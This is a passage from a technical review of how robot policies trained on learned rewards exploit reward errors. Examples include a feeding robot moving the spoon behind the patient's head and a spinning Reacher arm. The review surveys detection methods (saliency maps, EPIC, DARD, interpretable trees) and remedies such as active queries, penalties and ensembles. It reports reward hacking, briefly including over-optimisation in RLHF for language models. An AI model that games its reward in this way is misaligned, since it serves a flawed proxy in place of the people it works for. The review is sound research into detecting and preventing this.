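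If the robot treats that choice as a comparison of summed rewards, the result depends on the network's inputs. If the network receives only the distance after each step, the label means that $r(30) + r(20)$ is larger than $r(10) + r(20)$, so the network has to give the spoon a higher reward at 30 centimetres than at 10. A robot trained on this reward would have a reason to keep the spoon away from the patient.

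A network that also receives the movement can learn a reward for each step that equals the true reward plus $V$ of the next state minus $V$ of the current one. When each action has only one possible outcome, these step rewards add up to the negative of the regret, so they explain all the person's choices. They are also an instance of potential shaping, with $V$ as the potential, so the best policy stays the same. Mistaking regret for reward would therefore do no harm with complete data and the right inputs.

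The two ways of judging always agree on complete runs from the same starting position, because $V$ of the first state is the same for both runs and no reward remains to be earned at the end. They can disagree on short clips and on runs that start in positions of unequal difficulty. A patient might reasonably prefer a robot that coped well with a turned head to one that made poor use of an easy start.

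### Feeding studies with real participants

Three studies of assistive robots asked people what they wanted. They differ a good deal in how people expressed their preferences:

| Study | Participants | Source of the preferences | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Personalization in Human-Robot Interaction through Preference-based Action Representation Learning* | 8 adults, average age 28 | 200 comparisons per person | Ratings of satisfaction and personalisation |
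| *PrefCLM* | 10 university staff and students, average age 24.5 | Spoken wishes, which language models turned into scoring programs | The same ratings |
| Shankar and colleagues | 10 adults with paralysis, average age 45 | Questionnaire, comparisons and free comments on videos | Workload, users' ratings, therapists' reviews |

None of the three studies tested for misidentification, though the first came closest. Its participants sat in front of a real robot arm that had already learned in simulation to feed people. They compared ten pairs of runs in person and 190 on video, and the researchers fitted a separate reward to each person's labels. The researchers then adapted the robot in two ways. *Fine-tuning* continued to train the policy on the learned reward alone. PbARL, the researchers' own method, left the policy unchanged and learned to adjust its actions, balancing a higher learned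 reward against staying close to the original action.

Each participant then tried the original robot and both adapted ones, three times each in random order, and rated them from 1 to 5. People found the fine-tuned robot more personal than the original but were no more satisfied with it. It had learned to slow down for cautious users, for example, but it sometimes failed to bring the spoon close enough to the mouth. The robot adapted with PbARL scored significantly higher than the other two on satisfaction and personalisation.

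A spoon that moves at a pleasant speed but stops short of the mouth looks a lot like misidentification. Participants presumably cared whether the food arrived, so a reward that captured their wishes should have penalised stopping short. If the robot already reached the mouth in most of the runs they compared, few labels could have trained the network to reward reaching it. But the researchers don't report how accurately each learned reward predicted comparisons outside its training data, or whether it scored the fine-tuned robot above the original. Two hundred comparisons are also only about a quarter of the smallest training set in Tien and colleagues' study, so the learned rewards may simply have been inaccurate.

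The simulated part of the same study has a similar pattern. These are the results of fine-tuning for a simulated user with balanced preferences:

| Task | Success before | Success after | Learned reward before | Learned reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding | 92% | 73% | 11.2 | 45.6 |
| Drinking | 79% | 63% | 14.6 | 41.2 |
| Itch scratching | 71% | 55% | 10.9 | 43.3 |

The learned reward rose about threefold to fourfold while the robot got worse at its task. This would be misidentification if the robot also scored worse on the formula that produced the labels. That formula contained only penalties, such as those for speed, force, spilling and distance from the target, and no reward for completing the task. Even a perfectly learned reward might therefore have lowered the success rate. The researchers had the formula and could have scored the robot with it, but they measured personalisation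 by the learned reward. If that reward was misidentified, a robot that exploited its errors would look well personalised in the table.

In *PrefCLM*, participants told the robot what they wanted instead of labeling pairs of runs. Ten language-model agents then each wrote a program to score runs accordingly, and the combined scores determined the preference labels. About every two hours of training, three times in total, participants watched the robot and commented again, and the agents revised their programs. One sample comment is that the robot's path to the mouth is too direct and should curve more naturally.

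Participants were more satisfied with the resulting robot than with the original or a single-agent version. The study cites the risk that the generated preferences could be misidentified, and repeated comments are a sensible response because people can object to a bad habit before training ends. But the higher ratings show only that the robot improved on the alternatives, and are little evidence of whether the learned reward would still be right if training continued. The label errors also came from language models misinterpreting what people said, so the study can't show how people's own mistakes in comparing runs would affect a network.

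Shankar and colleagues worked with the people assistive robots are meant for, but their study has no learned reward that a robot could exploit. Participants watched videos of a robot fetching things in a kitchen and stated preferences about its speed, its distance from them and how often it should announce its actions. The researchers deliberately left out feeding. Giving free comments took about six minutes on average and answering a questionnaire about four, whereas making comparisons ran into the 30-minute limit. Participants also rated comparisons as more burdensome than free comments on every measure of workload.

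A language model turned the comments into decision trees, with rules such as keeping a larger distance when approaching from the user's weaker side. Participants mostly agreed that the rules suited them, and three occupational therapists judged the rules safe. No robot has used the rules yet, and the comparisons were too incomplete to produce a competing policy.

The same researchers question whether a single reward can represent what people want. Someone may prefer a fast robot to a slow one and a silent robot to a talkative one, yet strongly dislike a robot that is both fast and silent, because it startles them. The researchers give this as an example of cyclic preferences, but a reward network could represent it by learning that the combination is bad. Combinations were hard to learn in the scratching task, however. No reward can represent a real cycle, in which someone prefers A to B,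 B to C and C to A, because it would have to give A a higher return than itself.

Chan and colleagues simulated people partly because nobody has access to a real person's reward function, and people's own reports of it may be biased. Researchers testing with real people could rely on comparisons instead. They could hold back some of a participant's labels to measure test accuracy, then have the participant compare the trained robot with the original without knowing which is which. If the learned reward predicted the held-back labels well but scored the robot the participant rejected much higher than the other, that would be good evidence of misidentification.

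### The benchmark's reward is also a guess

The "true" reward in the feeding and scratching experiments is true only by definition. Its comfort penalties represent what the designers of Assistive Gym thought a patient would dislike, and the weights represent how much. Researchers who use the benchmark often change the weights to simulate different users, and this can reverse a label. The PbARL study distinguishes a neutral, a cautious and an impatient user. Take two runs that differ only in their costs for distance and speed. The slow run has a distance cost of 30 and a speed cost of 5, and the fast run has 20 and 15:

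| Simulated user | Weight on distance | Weight on speed | Total cost, slow run | Total cost, fast run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1 | 1 | 35 | 35 |
| Cautious | 1 | 2 | 40 | 50 |
| Impatient | 2 | 0.5 | 62.5 | 47.5 |

The cautious user prefers the slow run, the impatient user prefers the fast one, and the neutral user has no preference. The researchers invented all three sets of weights.

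Qin, Ban and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Human-Aware Robot Policies for Adaptive Assistance*, build this disagreement into the task. Their robot starts with a reward for completing the task, while the simulated person also penalizes spilled food, contact in the wrong place and excessive force, with weights that the robot has to estimate. They report better user satisfaction, but they calculate satisfaction from a formula whose weights they chose. The result shows that a robot can adapt to different weights on a known list of penalties, but not that it can learn a preference missing from the list, such as a patient's wish for the spoon to approach along a curve.

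Tien and colleagues don't need the formula to match any real patient's preferences. They ask whether a robot can recover a reward from choices based on that formula, and any reasonable formula would work for this. The robot's failures are judged by the benchmark's own standard, and a real patient is unlikely to want a spoon behind their head either. The successes are less informative about real patients. A robot that succeeds in 99% of simulated runs has learned what the designers expected patients to want, but a particular patient might still find it too fast or too close.

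## How can a misidentified reward be detected before the robot is used?

Tien and colleagues knew that their feeding robot had learned the wrong reward because they had the true reward and could score the finished policy with it. A designer who learns a reward from a real patient doesn't have the true reward, only the reward network, the recorded runs, a person who can judge which of two behaviours is better, and perhaps a simulator. Several of the proposed checks work with only these, but the most exact ones also need the true reward.

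### Saliency maps

A saliency map measures how strongly the learned reward depends on each input. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) applied saliency maps to reward networks in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, and believed they were the first to do so. One version feeds a single step of behaviour to the network, holds the weights fixed, and calculates the derivative of the reward with respect to each input. A positive derivative means that a small increase in that input would raise the reward.

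Tien and colleagues repeated the calculation at every step of a run. In feeding, the relevant input is the signed difference between the spoon's and the mouth's positions. For the spoon on a line, the correct reward $-|y|$ has a derivative of +1 in front of the mouth and −1 behind it, while the wrong reward $y$ has a derivative of +1 everywhere. The map of the reward learned in the actual feeding task showed the same fault, since its derivative stayed positive and hardly changed during the run.

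That error shows up only in a run where the spoon goes behind the head, because the correct reward and the wrong one have the same derivatives in a run that stops at the mouth. Tien and colleagues used a run from a policy they had already trained on the learned reward. A designer could avoid that training by placing the simulated spoon behind the head and calculating the derivative there.

Reacher's spinning arm was harder to diagnose because the derivative with respect to joint speed was small. The researchers therefore also mapped how much each input varied, and joint speed stood out. This map also came from the trained policy's run.

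Michaud and colleagues combined saliency maps with hand-made inputs. In one test, an agent on a small grid had to reach a goal block, and the reward network received pictures of the grid before and after each move. The saliency map showed that the reward depended almost entirely on the second picture. This was suspicious because an agent that reaches the goal covers it, so only the first picture shows where the goal was. The researchers guessed that the network gave a reward of 1 whenever it found no goal in the second picture. The reward then rose to nearly 1 when they erased the goal from a picture, and the reward for reaching the goal fell to nearly 0 when they added a second one.

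Although the rule was wrong, a policy trained on this reward did almost as well in a new grid with two goals as one trained on the true reward. The policy would have failed in a grid where the agent could destroy the goals. Michaud and colleagues conclude that saliency maps pick out many irrelevant differences along with the serious ones. Multiplying all rewards by ten changes every derivative but not the best policy, while a tiny change that swaps the ranking of the best two states can change the policy completely. They also warn that a map with no visible fault may give engineers a false sense of security.

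### EPIC distance

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a way to compare two rewards that ignores the harmless differences. They named it Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. Its first step removes potential shaping, the kind of added reward that cancels over a run, by converting each reward to a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

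Here $S$ and $S'$ are states and $A$ is an action, all drawn independently at random. If shaping lowers the reward for leaving state $s$, it lowers the average reward for leaving $s$ by the same amount, so subtracting that average cancels the change. The term for $s'$ works the same way, and the last term removes any constant.

The second step takes the correlation $\rho$ between the two converted rewards over a chosen set of transitions and turns it into a distance:

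$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.707 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Doubling a reward does not change the distance.

The spoon on a line shows how much the result depends on the chosen states. For rewards that depend only on position, the first step changes nothing that affects the correlation, so one can correlate $y$ with $-|y|$ directly:

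| Spoon positions in the comparison | Correlation | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|
| −20, −10, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| −20, −10, 0, 10, 20 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 0, 10, 20 | −1 | 1 |

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits how much true reward a robot loses by following the best policy for the learned reward. The limit is proportional to a number $K$, which is large when either reward's best policy visits transitions that are rare in the chosen set. If the set omits a transition that either policy visits, the proof gives no guarantee.

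Gleave and colleagues also built a reward to exploit this weakness. In a maze, their "Mirage" reward matched the true reward except near one remote spot, where it was higher than at the real goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.017 on runs with random actions and 0.00005 on expert runs, but 0.397 on a mixture of the two. Policies trained on it had an average return of −30.4, against −5.2 with the true reward. Gleave and colleagues therefore recommend using data that broadly cover the plausible transitions. However, the feeding data also mixed expert and random behaviour, and the spoon still rarely went behind the head.

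Tien and colleagues measured the distance between learned and true rewards on two sets of states, those in the reward's training data and those reached in policy training:

| Learned reward | Training states | States reached in policy training |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy labels | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| Error-free labels | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
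| Food measurements missing | 0.684 | 0.699 |
| All causal features present | 0.165 | 0.309 |

On the training states alone, the noisy labels and the larger network look better than their alternatives, but both look worse on the states reached in policy training. The larger network's reward had a correlation of about 0.91 with the true reward on the training states. On the states reached in policy training, its distance was 0.707, which means it had essentially no correlation with the true reward.

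The reward without food measurements scores poorly on both sets. Its fault probably showed in the recorded runs, because random actions had often spilled the food. EPIC on training states can therefore detect a reward that is wrong about behaviour seen in training, but not one that is wrong only about other behaviour.

A distance is also hard to judge by itself. The reward learned from noisy labels produced a much worse robot, but its distance on the states from policy training was 0.164, about half that of a reward whose robot succeeded in 97.3% of runs (0.309). The two rewards with a distance of 0.165 on the training states are probably the same reward. If so, its distance was 0.130 on one set of states from policy training and 0.309 on another.

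The more informative column requires both the true reward and a trained policy, and anyone who has both can score the policy directly. EPIC is still useful in research because it can help distinguish a bad reward from bad policy training. When the true reward is unavailable, Gleave and colleagues suggest measuring the distances between rewards learned by different methods or from different data. They reason that a large cluster of similar rewards is more likely to be correct. Such a cluster would be weak evidence in feeding, where many networks trained on the same runs could easily share the same error behind the head.

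### DARD

EPIC's first step pairs states at random, so it may evaluate a learned reward on a transition in which the robot jumps across the room in one step. The reward is unreliable there because the training data contained nothing like it. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) replace the random next states with ones predicted by a model of the robot's movements, and call the result the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD).

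In one version of Reacher, a policy trained on a preference-based reward earned 32.8, while one trained on a reward fitted directly to numerical scores earned 82.3. Yet the preference-based reward was slightly closer to the true reward in EPIC distance (0.165 against 0.182, on states from random actions). It was correctly further away in DARD distance (0.064 against 0.050), but the gap is small for such a large difference in performance.

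Tien and colleagues suggest trying DARD on misidentified rewards, but it may not suit feeding. DARD was designed to avoid scoring impossible transitions, but their reward network receives only the current state and action, so it never has to score such transitions under EPIC. Wulfe and colleagues found that DARD works poorly when time steps are short and the reward changes smoothly with distance to a goal, because nearby transitions then have almost the same reward and small errors dominate the comparison. The feeding simulator takes ten steps per second, and distance to the mouth is a main term of its reward. Like EPIC, DARD also needs a true reward for comparison.

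### Measuring how far the policy strays

A designer can check whether the trained policy has left familiar territory without knowing the true reward. Tien and colleagues took 50 runs from the reward's training data and 50 from the trained policy, split them into single steps, and trained a classifier to tell which set each step came from. If $c$ is the classifier's probability that a step came from the policy, then for an ideal classifier

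$$\log\frac{c}{1-c} = \log\frac{p_{\text{policy}}(s,a)}{p_{\text{data}}(s,a)}$$

Averaging this quantity over the policy's steps estimates the KL divergence in one direction, and averaging its negative over the recorded steps estimates the divergence in the other direction. The researchers report the sum of the two estimates. If the two are equal, a sum of 4.7 corresponds to typical odds of about 11 to 1 that a step came from its actual source.

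The divergence tracked the failure well when the feeding reward lacked food measurements, rising to 45.731 from 4.732 with all the causal features. But 45.731 corresponds to odds of more than eight billion to one, which a classifier can't establish from about 10,000 steps on each side. The value is better read as a sign that the two sets of steps are very easy to tell apart than as a precise measurement.

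Elsewhere, the divergence was a poor guide. Removing the distractors in feeding raised it from 4.732 to 6.985, though Tien and colleagues describe that change only as unhelpful. Adding a fourth layer to the feeding network raised it from 4.732 to 9.909, although they report that feeding with the large dataset benefited from bigger networks. In Reacher, adding a fourth layer raised it from 22.187 to 88.927, and the largest networks did perform worse.

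Unfamiliar behaviour isn't necessarily bad. Most of the recorded runs included random actions, so even a perfect feeding policy would differ from them. The divergence of a policy trained on the true reward would show how much difference to expect, but the researchers don't report it. A high divergence is a reason to look at the robot's behaviour, and a person still has to decide whether it is good.

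### Reward models that people can read

Another approach replaces the neural network with a model simple enough to inspect. In *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, Kalra and Brown (2023) fit a decision tree to preference labels with the Bradley-Terry model. Each branching point calculates a probability of going left or right, and each end point, or leaf, holds a reward. Because the probabilities change smoothly with the tree's weights, ordinary neural network training can fit the whole tree at once.

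Their clearest example is CartPole, in which a cart has to balance a pole without leaving a short track. The training runs used random actions, and the pole nearly always fell long before the cart reached the end of the track. The tree had only three branching points. Kalra and Brown could see that it rewarded a small pole angle but had no clear boundary at the ends of the track. They then trained policies from the usual starting position and from the edge of the track, and scored them out of 200:

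| Reward used for training | Usual start | Start at the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, using only the most probable leaf | 200.0 | 7.7 |
| Tree, averaging all leaves | 190.9 | 8.8 |
| Neural network | 156.3 | 20.7 |
| True reward | 200.0 | 172.0 |

They call this silent misalignment because ordinary tests of the policy don't reveal it. The neural network had the same fault, but they found it only after training a policy.

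The method also revealed an error in the reward learned for the Atari game Beam Rider. The tree gave no reward to frames in which the player had just destroyed an enemy ship. The screen flashes yellow both then and when the player loses a life, and the tree had apparently associated the flash with losing. Agents trained on the tree's reward moved to one side of the screen and never fired. Agents trained on a neural network reward did the same, but the researchers couldn't diagnose that reward's fault in advance.

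A reward from a single leaf is easy to trace, but in the Atari games the trees did best when the reward was averaged over all the leaves, which is much harder to follow. Even then, they scored lower than the neural network on a measure that leaves out the best and worst runs: 29.3 against 48.9 in Breakout, and 94.9 against 254.9 in Beam Rider. Deeper trees were also harder to understand.

In feeding, each branching point of such a tree could combine all 40 inputs. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that rules with many inputs are far harder to interpret, and uses trees whose rules each test a single input against a threshold. A single-input tree for feeding might contain the rule "if the spoon is past the mouth, give less reward". A designer could notice if this rule were missing, but only if they knew to look for it. Kalra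 and Brown knew that the cart had to stay on the track, while a patient's reward may depend on wishes the designer has never heard of.

### Checks that need only a person's judgement

Only the two distances strictly require the true reward:

| Check | Needs the true reward? | Needs a trained policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | No | No, but its runs may expose the error |
| Hand-made inputs | No | No |
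| EPIC or DARD | Yes | Only to test the states it reaches |
| Classifier divergence | No | Yes |
| Reading a decision tree | No | No |
| Comparing the reward's ranking with a person's | No | No |
| Watching the trained robot | No | Yes |

Hand-made inputs are probably the easiest way to test for the feeding error. The designer could use the simulator to place the spoon at the mouth and then behind the head, and check which position the network scores higher. The designer only has to know which position is better, but someone has to think of the bad position before the robot finds it.

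Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, put a number on the agreement between a reward and a person's ranking of runs. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is

$$\sigma = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

where $P$ is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank the same way, $Q$ the number they rank in opposite ways, and $X_0$ and $Y_0$ the numbers tied only by the reward or only by the person. It runs from −1 to 1. In a study with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, access to the coefficient raised the rate at which they chose rewards that produced good policies by 41%.

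Those practitioners were choosing among candidate rewards for a simple test task. Like test accuracy, the coefficient can be high for a misidentified reward. Without ties, it equals twice the accuracy minus one, so the feeding reward's 97.6% accuracy becomes a coefficient of about 0.95.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) nevertheless uses the coefficient in place of policy training, which is resource-intensive in its environments. It argues that the coefficient covers all trajectories, not only those ranked highest, and is a strong measure when the evaluation set is large and diverse. That makes sense for judging a reward as a whole, but policy training searches for the highest-ranked behaviour, so a designer worried about misidentification should check that behaviour first.

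The most direct way to detect a misidentified reward is to train a policy on it in simulation and show the resulting behaviour to a person, who can see that a spoon behind the head is wrong without needing a formula. The learned reward can help choose which runs to show. In the feeding task, the policy trained on the learned reward scored more than twice as high under that reward as the policy trained on the true reward. A designer without the true reward could make a similar comparison with the best recorded run. If the new policy scores twice as high as an expert, it has either found a much better way to feed someone or exploited an error in the learned reward, and a person can usually tell which by watching.

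Watching the robot can also mislead. Gleave and colleagues point out that a robot may behave badly even with the right reward, because policy training failed. It may also behave well with a wrong reward. For example, if a person prefers A to B and B to C, but the robot has learned to prefer A to C and C to B, it will still choose A. The error appears only when A becomes unavailable, perhaps because the patient has turned their head. The person should therefore watch the robot start from many different positions.

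Rare failures take many runs to find. The feeding robot that succeeded in 60.3% of runs would have about an 8% chance of succeeding in five runs in a row. If a robot succeeded in 97.3% of runs, a person would have to watch about 110 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

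## Do more data, better-chosen comparisons or penalties solve the problem?

A designer who sees the robot carry the spoon behind the patient's head can record that run, ask the person to compare it with a good one, and refit the reward. Christiano and colleagues normally collected comparisons in this way throughout training. A designer can also select more informative comparisons, or discourage the robot from behaviour that the comparisons didn't cover.

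### Comparing the robot's latest behaviour

In the spoon example, a single new label could correct the reward. Under the wrong reward, $y$, the probability that the person prefers the run that stops at the mouth is about $e^{-70}$, so fitting the label would push the network strongly away from $y$.

Tien and colleagues started with a reward fitted to recorded runs and a policy trained on that reward, then updated both over 50 rounds. In each round, they recorded 10 runs of the latest policy, compared them with each other and with the original runs, and added the labels to the data. They then continued training the reward network for 10 more passes through the data and the policy for 100 more iterations. Test error stayed very low, but the policy's true reward and success rate remained poor.

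The 500 new runs outnumber the 324 in the largest original dataset, so too few runs is not an obvious explanation. The researchers call the experiment preliminary and don't explain the failure. The schedule of reward updates may be partly responsible. If an iteration means one training batch, a feeding policy would practise for 9,600 runs between updates, and only ten runs per round would receive labels. The policy could stop making one error after an update and learn another before the next update.

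The labels may also have contained less information than one would expect from their number. With the largest dataset, the first round would add 3,285 labels to the existing 52,326. Only 45 of the new labels would compare two new runs, and the other 3,240 would compare a new run with an old one. If the new policy is bad, most of those 3,240 would show that the new run was worse overall, but not which steps made it worse. In the scratching task, the network might still fail to learn what counts as a scratch, however many circling runs the person rejected.

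A similar approach worked better in *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026). A simulated arm has to open a drawer, using the learned reward to plan as it moves. At each step, the planner draws 256 candidate action sequences around a policy copied from demonstrations, scores them with the learned reward, and carries out the first action of their weighted average. The planner searches harder when it puts more weight on the top-scoring candidates.

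With 500 labels on recorded runs, hard search earned a true return of 504 and opened the drawer in 11 of 20 runs. Replacing half of those labels with comparisons of the planner's own runs raised the return to 834, and the drawer opened in 8 of 10 runs. Using 2,000 labels on recorded runs instead gave a return of 948. In a second task, sliding a plate, 2,000 labels on recorded runs still didn't make hard search safe. Its return was 319, compared with 977 for gentle search.

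The planner may have been easier to correct than Tien and colleagues' policies because it starts from the copied policy at every step, while a trained policy can drift further with each round. The labels on the planner's own runs also came from a program. One of the researchers labelled 300 recorded drawer pairs by eye. The reward learned from those labels predicted held-out answers with 97% accuracy, but hard search never opened the drawer in 20 runs, while the copied policy alone opened it every time.

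Those labels included 55 pairs that the researcher couldn't tell apart. With all 300 pairs ordered by true return, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. With only the 245 decided pairs in their true order, it never did. Dropping 55 random pairs instead also gave 6 of 10, so the close pairs seem to have been the important ones. More comparisons from people may not supply this information if people still can't tell such pairs apart.

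### Choosing informative comparisons

A robot can choose its questions by *information gain*, the amount by which it expects an answer to reduce its uncertainty about the reward. Let $\theta$ be the reward's unknown weights, $D$ the answers so far, and $q$ the answer to a proposed question. The information gain is

$$I = H(\theta \mid D) - \mathbb{E}_q\big[H(\theta \mid D, q)\big]$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the robot considers the spoon rewards $y$ and $-|y|$ equally likely, its uncertainty is one bit. Both rewards predict the same answer for two runs in front of the face, so that question gains nothing. They predict opposite answers when one run stops at the mouth and the other goes behind the head, so that question gains almost the whole bit.

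The method can choose this question only if it has a run behind the head to show and has not ruled out either reward. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) tests the method on six small grid tasks with misleading cues. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves. In runs that go straight to the goal and stop there, calm water coincides with success, but the agent can calm the water by stopping anywhere. In the other three tasks, the goal is usually in one place or the key to fetch is usually yellow, and this changes when the policy is tested.

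The IMPEC method keeps a ranked list of runs. It selects the run whose place on the list would be most informative, then finds that place by having the run compared with those already ranked. A run that beats the middle one belongs in the better half, so each answer can halve the remaining possibilities. Sorting 30 runs takes at most 119 error-free answers, and the finished ranking implies labels for all 435 pairs. IMPEC estimates uncertainty with a *Bayesian neural network*, which has a probability distribution over each weight instead of a single value.

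The table gives the average true return over five training runs, with standard deviations. The last column gives the p-value for IMPEC against ordinary preference learning, which is the probability of at least this much improvement if the methods were equally good.

| Task | Ordinary preference learning | Information gain on single pairs | IMPEC | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty grid | 12.90 ± 8.20 | 7.33 ± 9.98 | 18.13 ± 2.15 | 0.10 |
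| Moving obstacles | 7.17 ± 6.56 | 5.34 ± 6.75 | 11.78 ± 2.82 | 0.09 |
| Lava | 8.70 ± 12.83 | 13.33 ± 8.35 | 17.65 ± 1.97 | 0.08 |
| Lava, changed goal position | 3.51 ± 1.26 | 3.60 ± 1.52 | 7.21 ± 2.20 | 0.01 |
| Fetch a key | 10.60 ± 2.85 | 9.93 ± 2.47 | 11.52 ± 1.17 | 0.26 |
| Go to a door | 1.58 ± 0.31 | 1.55 ± 0.48 | 1.67 ± 0.53 | 0.37 |

IMPEC doubled the average return on Lava, mainly because it avoided the total failures of some ordinary runs. Chen and colleagues describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong. In a larger test with 25 training runs per method, IMPEC failed twice, while ordinary learning and information gain without the chain each failed six times, so choosing informative pairs wasn't enough by itself.

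The chain does reduce the number of comparisons needed. In another test, ordinary learning needed 1,500 to become as consistent as IMPEC was with 300. But a single mistake can also produce many wrong labels. If the person wrongly rejects the best run in its first comparison, that run ends up in the lower half of the chain, and the method wrongly labels it as worse than every run ranked above it. Chen and colleagues kept label noise low in their experiments and acknowledge that IMPEC may be sensitive to it.

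Another drawback of information gain is that it counts certainty about every weight, even those that hardly affect what the robot does. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, instead choose questions that should make the remaining plausible rewards imply similar behaviour. The designer decides how to measure this, for example by whether two rewards give a set of runs similar rankings. The runs can come from the setting where the robot will eventually work, even if the person answers questions about a different setting.

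They tested this in Assistive Gym's feeding environment. The simulated person compared runs of a Sawyer robot arm, and the learned reward had to apply to a Jaco arm. Over 100 repetitions, all three versions of the method matched the true reward better than ordinary information gain did. However, they didn't train a policy on the learned reward. They also fixed the reward's form as the negative distance to an unknown goal position, so the robot couldn't mistakenly learn a signed difference.

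To prevent misidentification, the designer would need to include comparisons of runs like those a policy will produce when it exploits the reward, but these are hard to predict before training. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, recommend asking the person about the current policy's recent runs. In a simple navigation task, they found that questions chosen for disagreement among several reward networks were often about places the current policy no longer visited. In their walking tasks, taking even 20% of the questions from the agent's whole history made learning less efficient. Asking about recent runs makes the reward accurate around the current policy, so the person has to keep answering questions as the policy changes.

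### Penalties for unfamiliar behaviour

A penalty could keep the policy close to the recorded runs without any new labels. Tien and colleagues built one from the kind of classifier that they used to estimate divergence. With $c$ as its probability that a step came from the trained policy, the penalised reward is roughly

$$\hat r(s,a) - \lambda \log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The experiments used penalty weights of $\lambda = 0$, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. None of the penalties helped, and performance and misidentification reportedly became even worse.

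The policy apparently exploited the penalty as well as the learned reward. When the classifier classifies a step as recorded, the logarithm is negative, so subtracting it gives the robot a bonus. At $c = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 10$, that bonus is about 46 per step. The researchers didn't update the classifier during policy training, so it couldn't learn from new behaviour that it had wrongly classified as familiar.

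The recorded runs were also a poor standard to imitate. If the six noise levels contributed equally, about half of all recorded actions were random, so a policy that matched the data closely would feed the patient badly. The penalty would count against a policy that fed the patient well, because its actions would be more consistent than the recorded ones.

Language-model training usually uses a different penalty, which *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes. It penalises the difference between the probabilities that the new model and a fixed reference model give each word or word fragment. Both models' probabilities are available directly, so there is no separate classifier whose errors the new model could exploit. But similar actions can lead a robot to very different states. If an arm moves one millimetre too far at each step,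 it is 20 centimetres off after 200 steps.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore compare how often two policies visit each state and action. They call the reward used for training a *proxy*, and start from a base policy under whose behaviour the proxy and the true reward have a correlation $r$. Their method maximises

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) - \sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})}$$

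where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the base policy. The $\chi^2$ divergence punishes rare states much more heavily than KL divergence does. In a state that the new policy visits 100 times as often as the base policy, the term inside the KL average is about 4.6, while the term inside the $\chi^2$ average is about 100. Laidlaw and colleagues also use a classifier to estimate the penalty, but keep retraining it as the policy changes.

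One of their tests simulates a device that gives insulin to patients with diabetes, with a hand-written proxy that puts too much weight on the cost of insulin:

| Training method | True reward, in thousands |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| Proxy without a penalty | −599.0 |
| Proxy with a KL penalty on actions | −73.4 |
| Proxy with a $\chi^2$ penalty on states and actions | −47.6 |
| True reward | −43.4 |

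The penalty on states and actions recovered most of the possible improvement, while the penalty on actions only prevented a very bad result. The table gives the best result among several penalty weights, chosen using the true reward, which a designer would not have in practice. The formula for the weight also works poorly in the spoon example. If the base policy never goes behind the head, the two rewards have a correlation of 1, so the formula sets the penalty's weight to zero. The guarantee then depends entirely on the theorem's condition that the new policy visits only states and actions that the base policy visits.

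Any such penalty also needs a good base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that staying close to a bad policy limits the robot's performance, while weakening the penalty lets the robot exploit the reward again. For feeding, the expert runs alone would be a better standard than the mixture of expert and random behaviour.

Offline reinforcement learning faces a related problem. It trains a policy entirely from recorded data, so it has to restrict actions whose consequences the data don't show. In the feeding study, the simulator can show where an unfamiliar action leads, but the learned reward may still score the result wrongly. Laidlaw and colleagues leave open whether offline methods would prevent a policy from exploiting such errors.

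### Ensembles and cautious planning

A designer can also fit several reward networks to the same labels and lower the reward for behaviour that they score differently. One rule uses the lowest score, and another subtracts a multiple of the scores' variance from their average. Both rules apply the pessimism that the theory recommends, but they fail when the networks share an error. If four networks score the spoon behind the head at about +40 and a fifth scores it at −40, using the lowest score deters the robot, but it doesn't if all five scores lie between +35 and +45.

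Bakshi and Bose found that disagreement among their five networks underestimated the actual error by a factor of up to 2.8. They compared an ensemble rule, which subtracts one standard deviation from the average, with a limit on how hard the planner may search. To set the limit, someone ranks 100 pairs of the planner's own candidate sequences. The more often the learned reward matches those rankings, the harder the planner may search. If the reward matches them no more often than chance, the planner averages its candidates without using the reward.

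Each cell gives the average true return, followed by the number of successful runs:

| Method | Drawer, 500 program labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate, 500 program labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied policy, no reward | 898 (10/10) | 898 (10/10) | 1,111 (10/10) |
| Hard search | 504 (11/20) | 216 (0/20) | 436 (15/20) |
| Hard search, cautious ensemble | 801 (10/10) | 261 (1/10) | 406 (8/10) |
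| Calibrated limit | 840 (50/50) | 852 (50/50) | 959 (50/50) |

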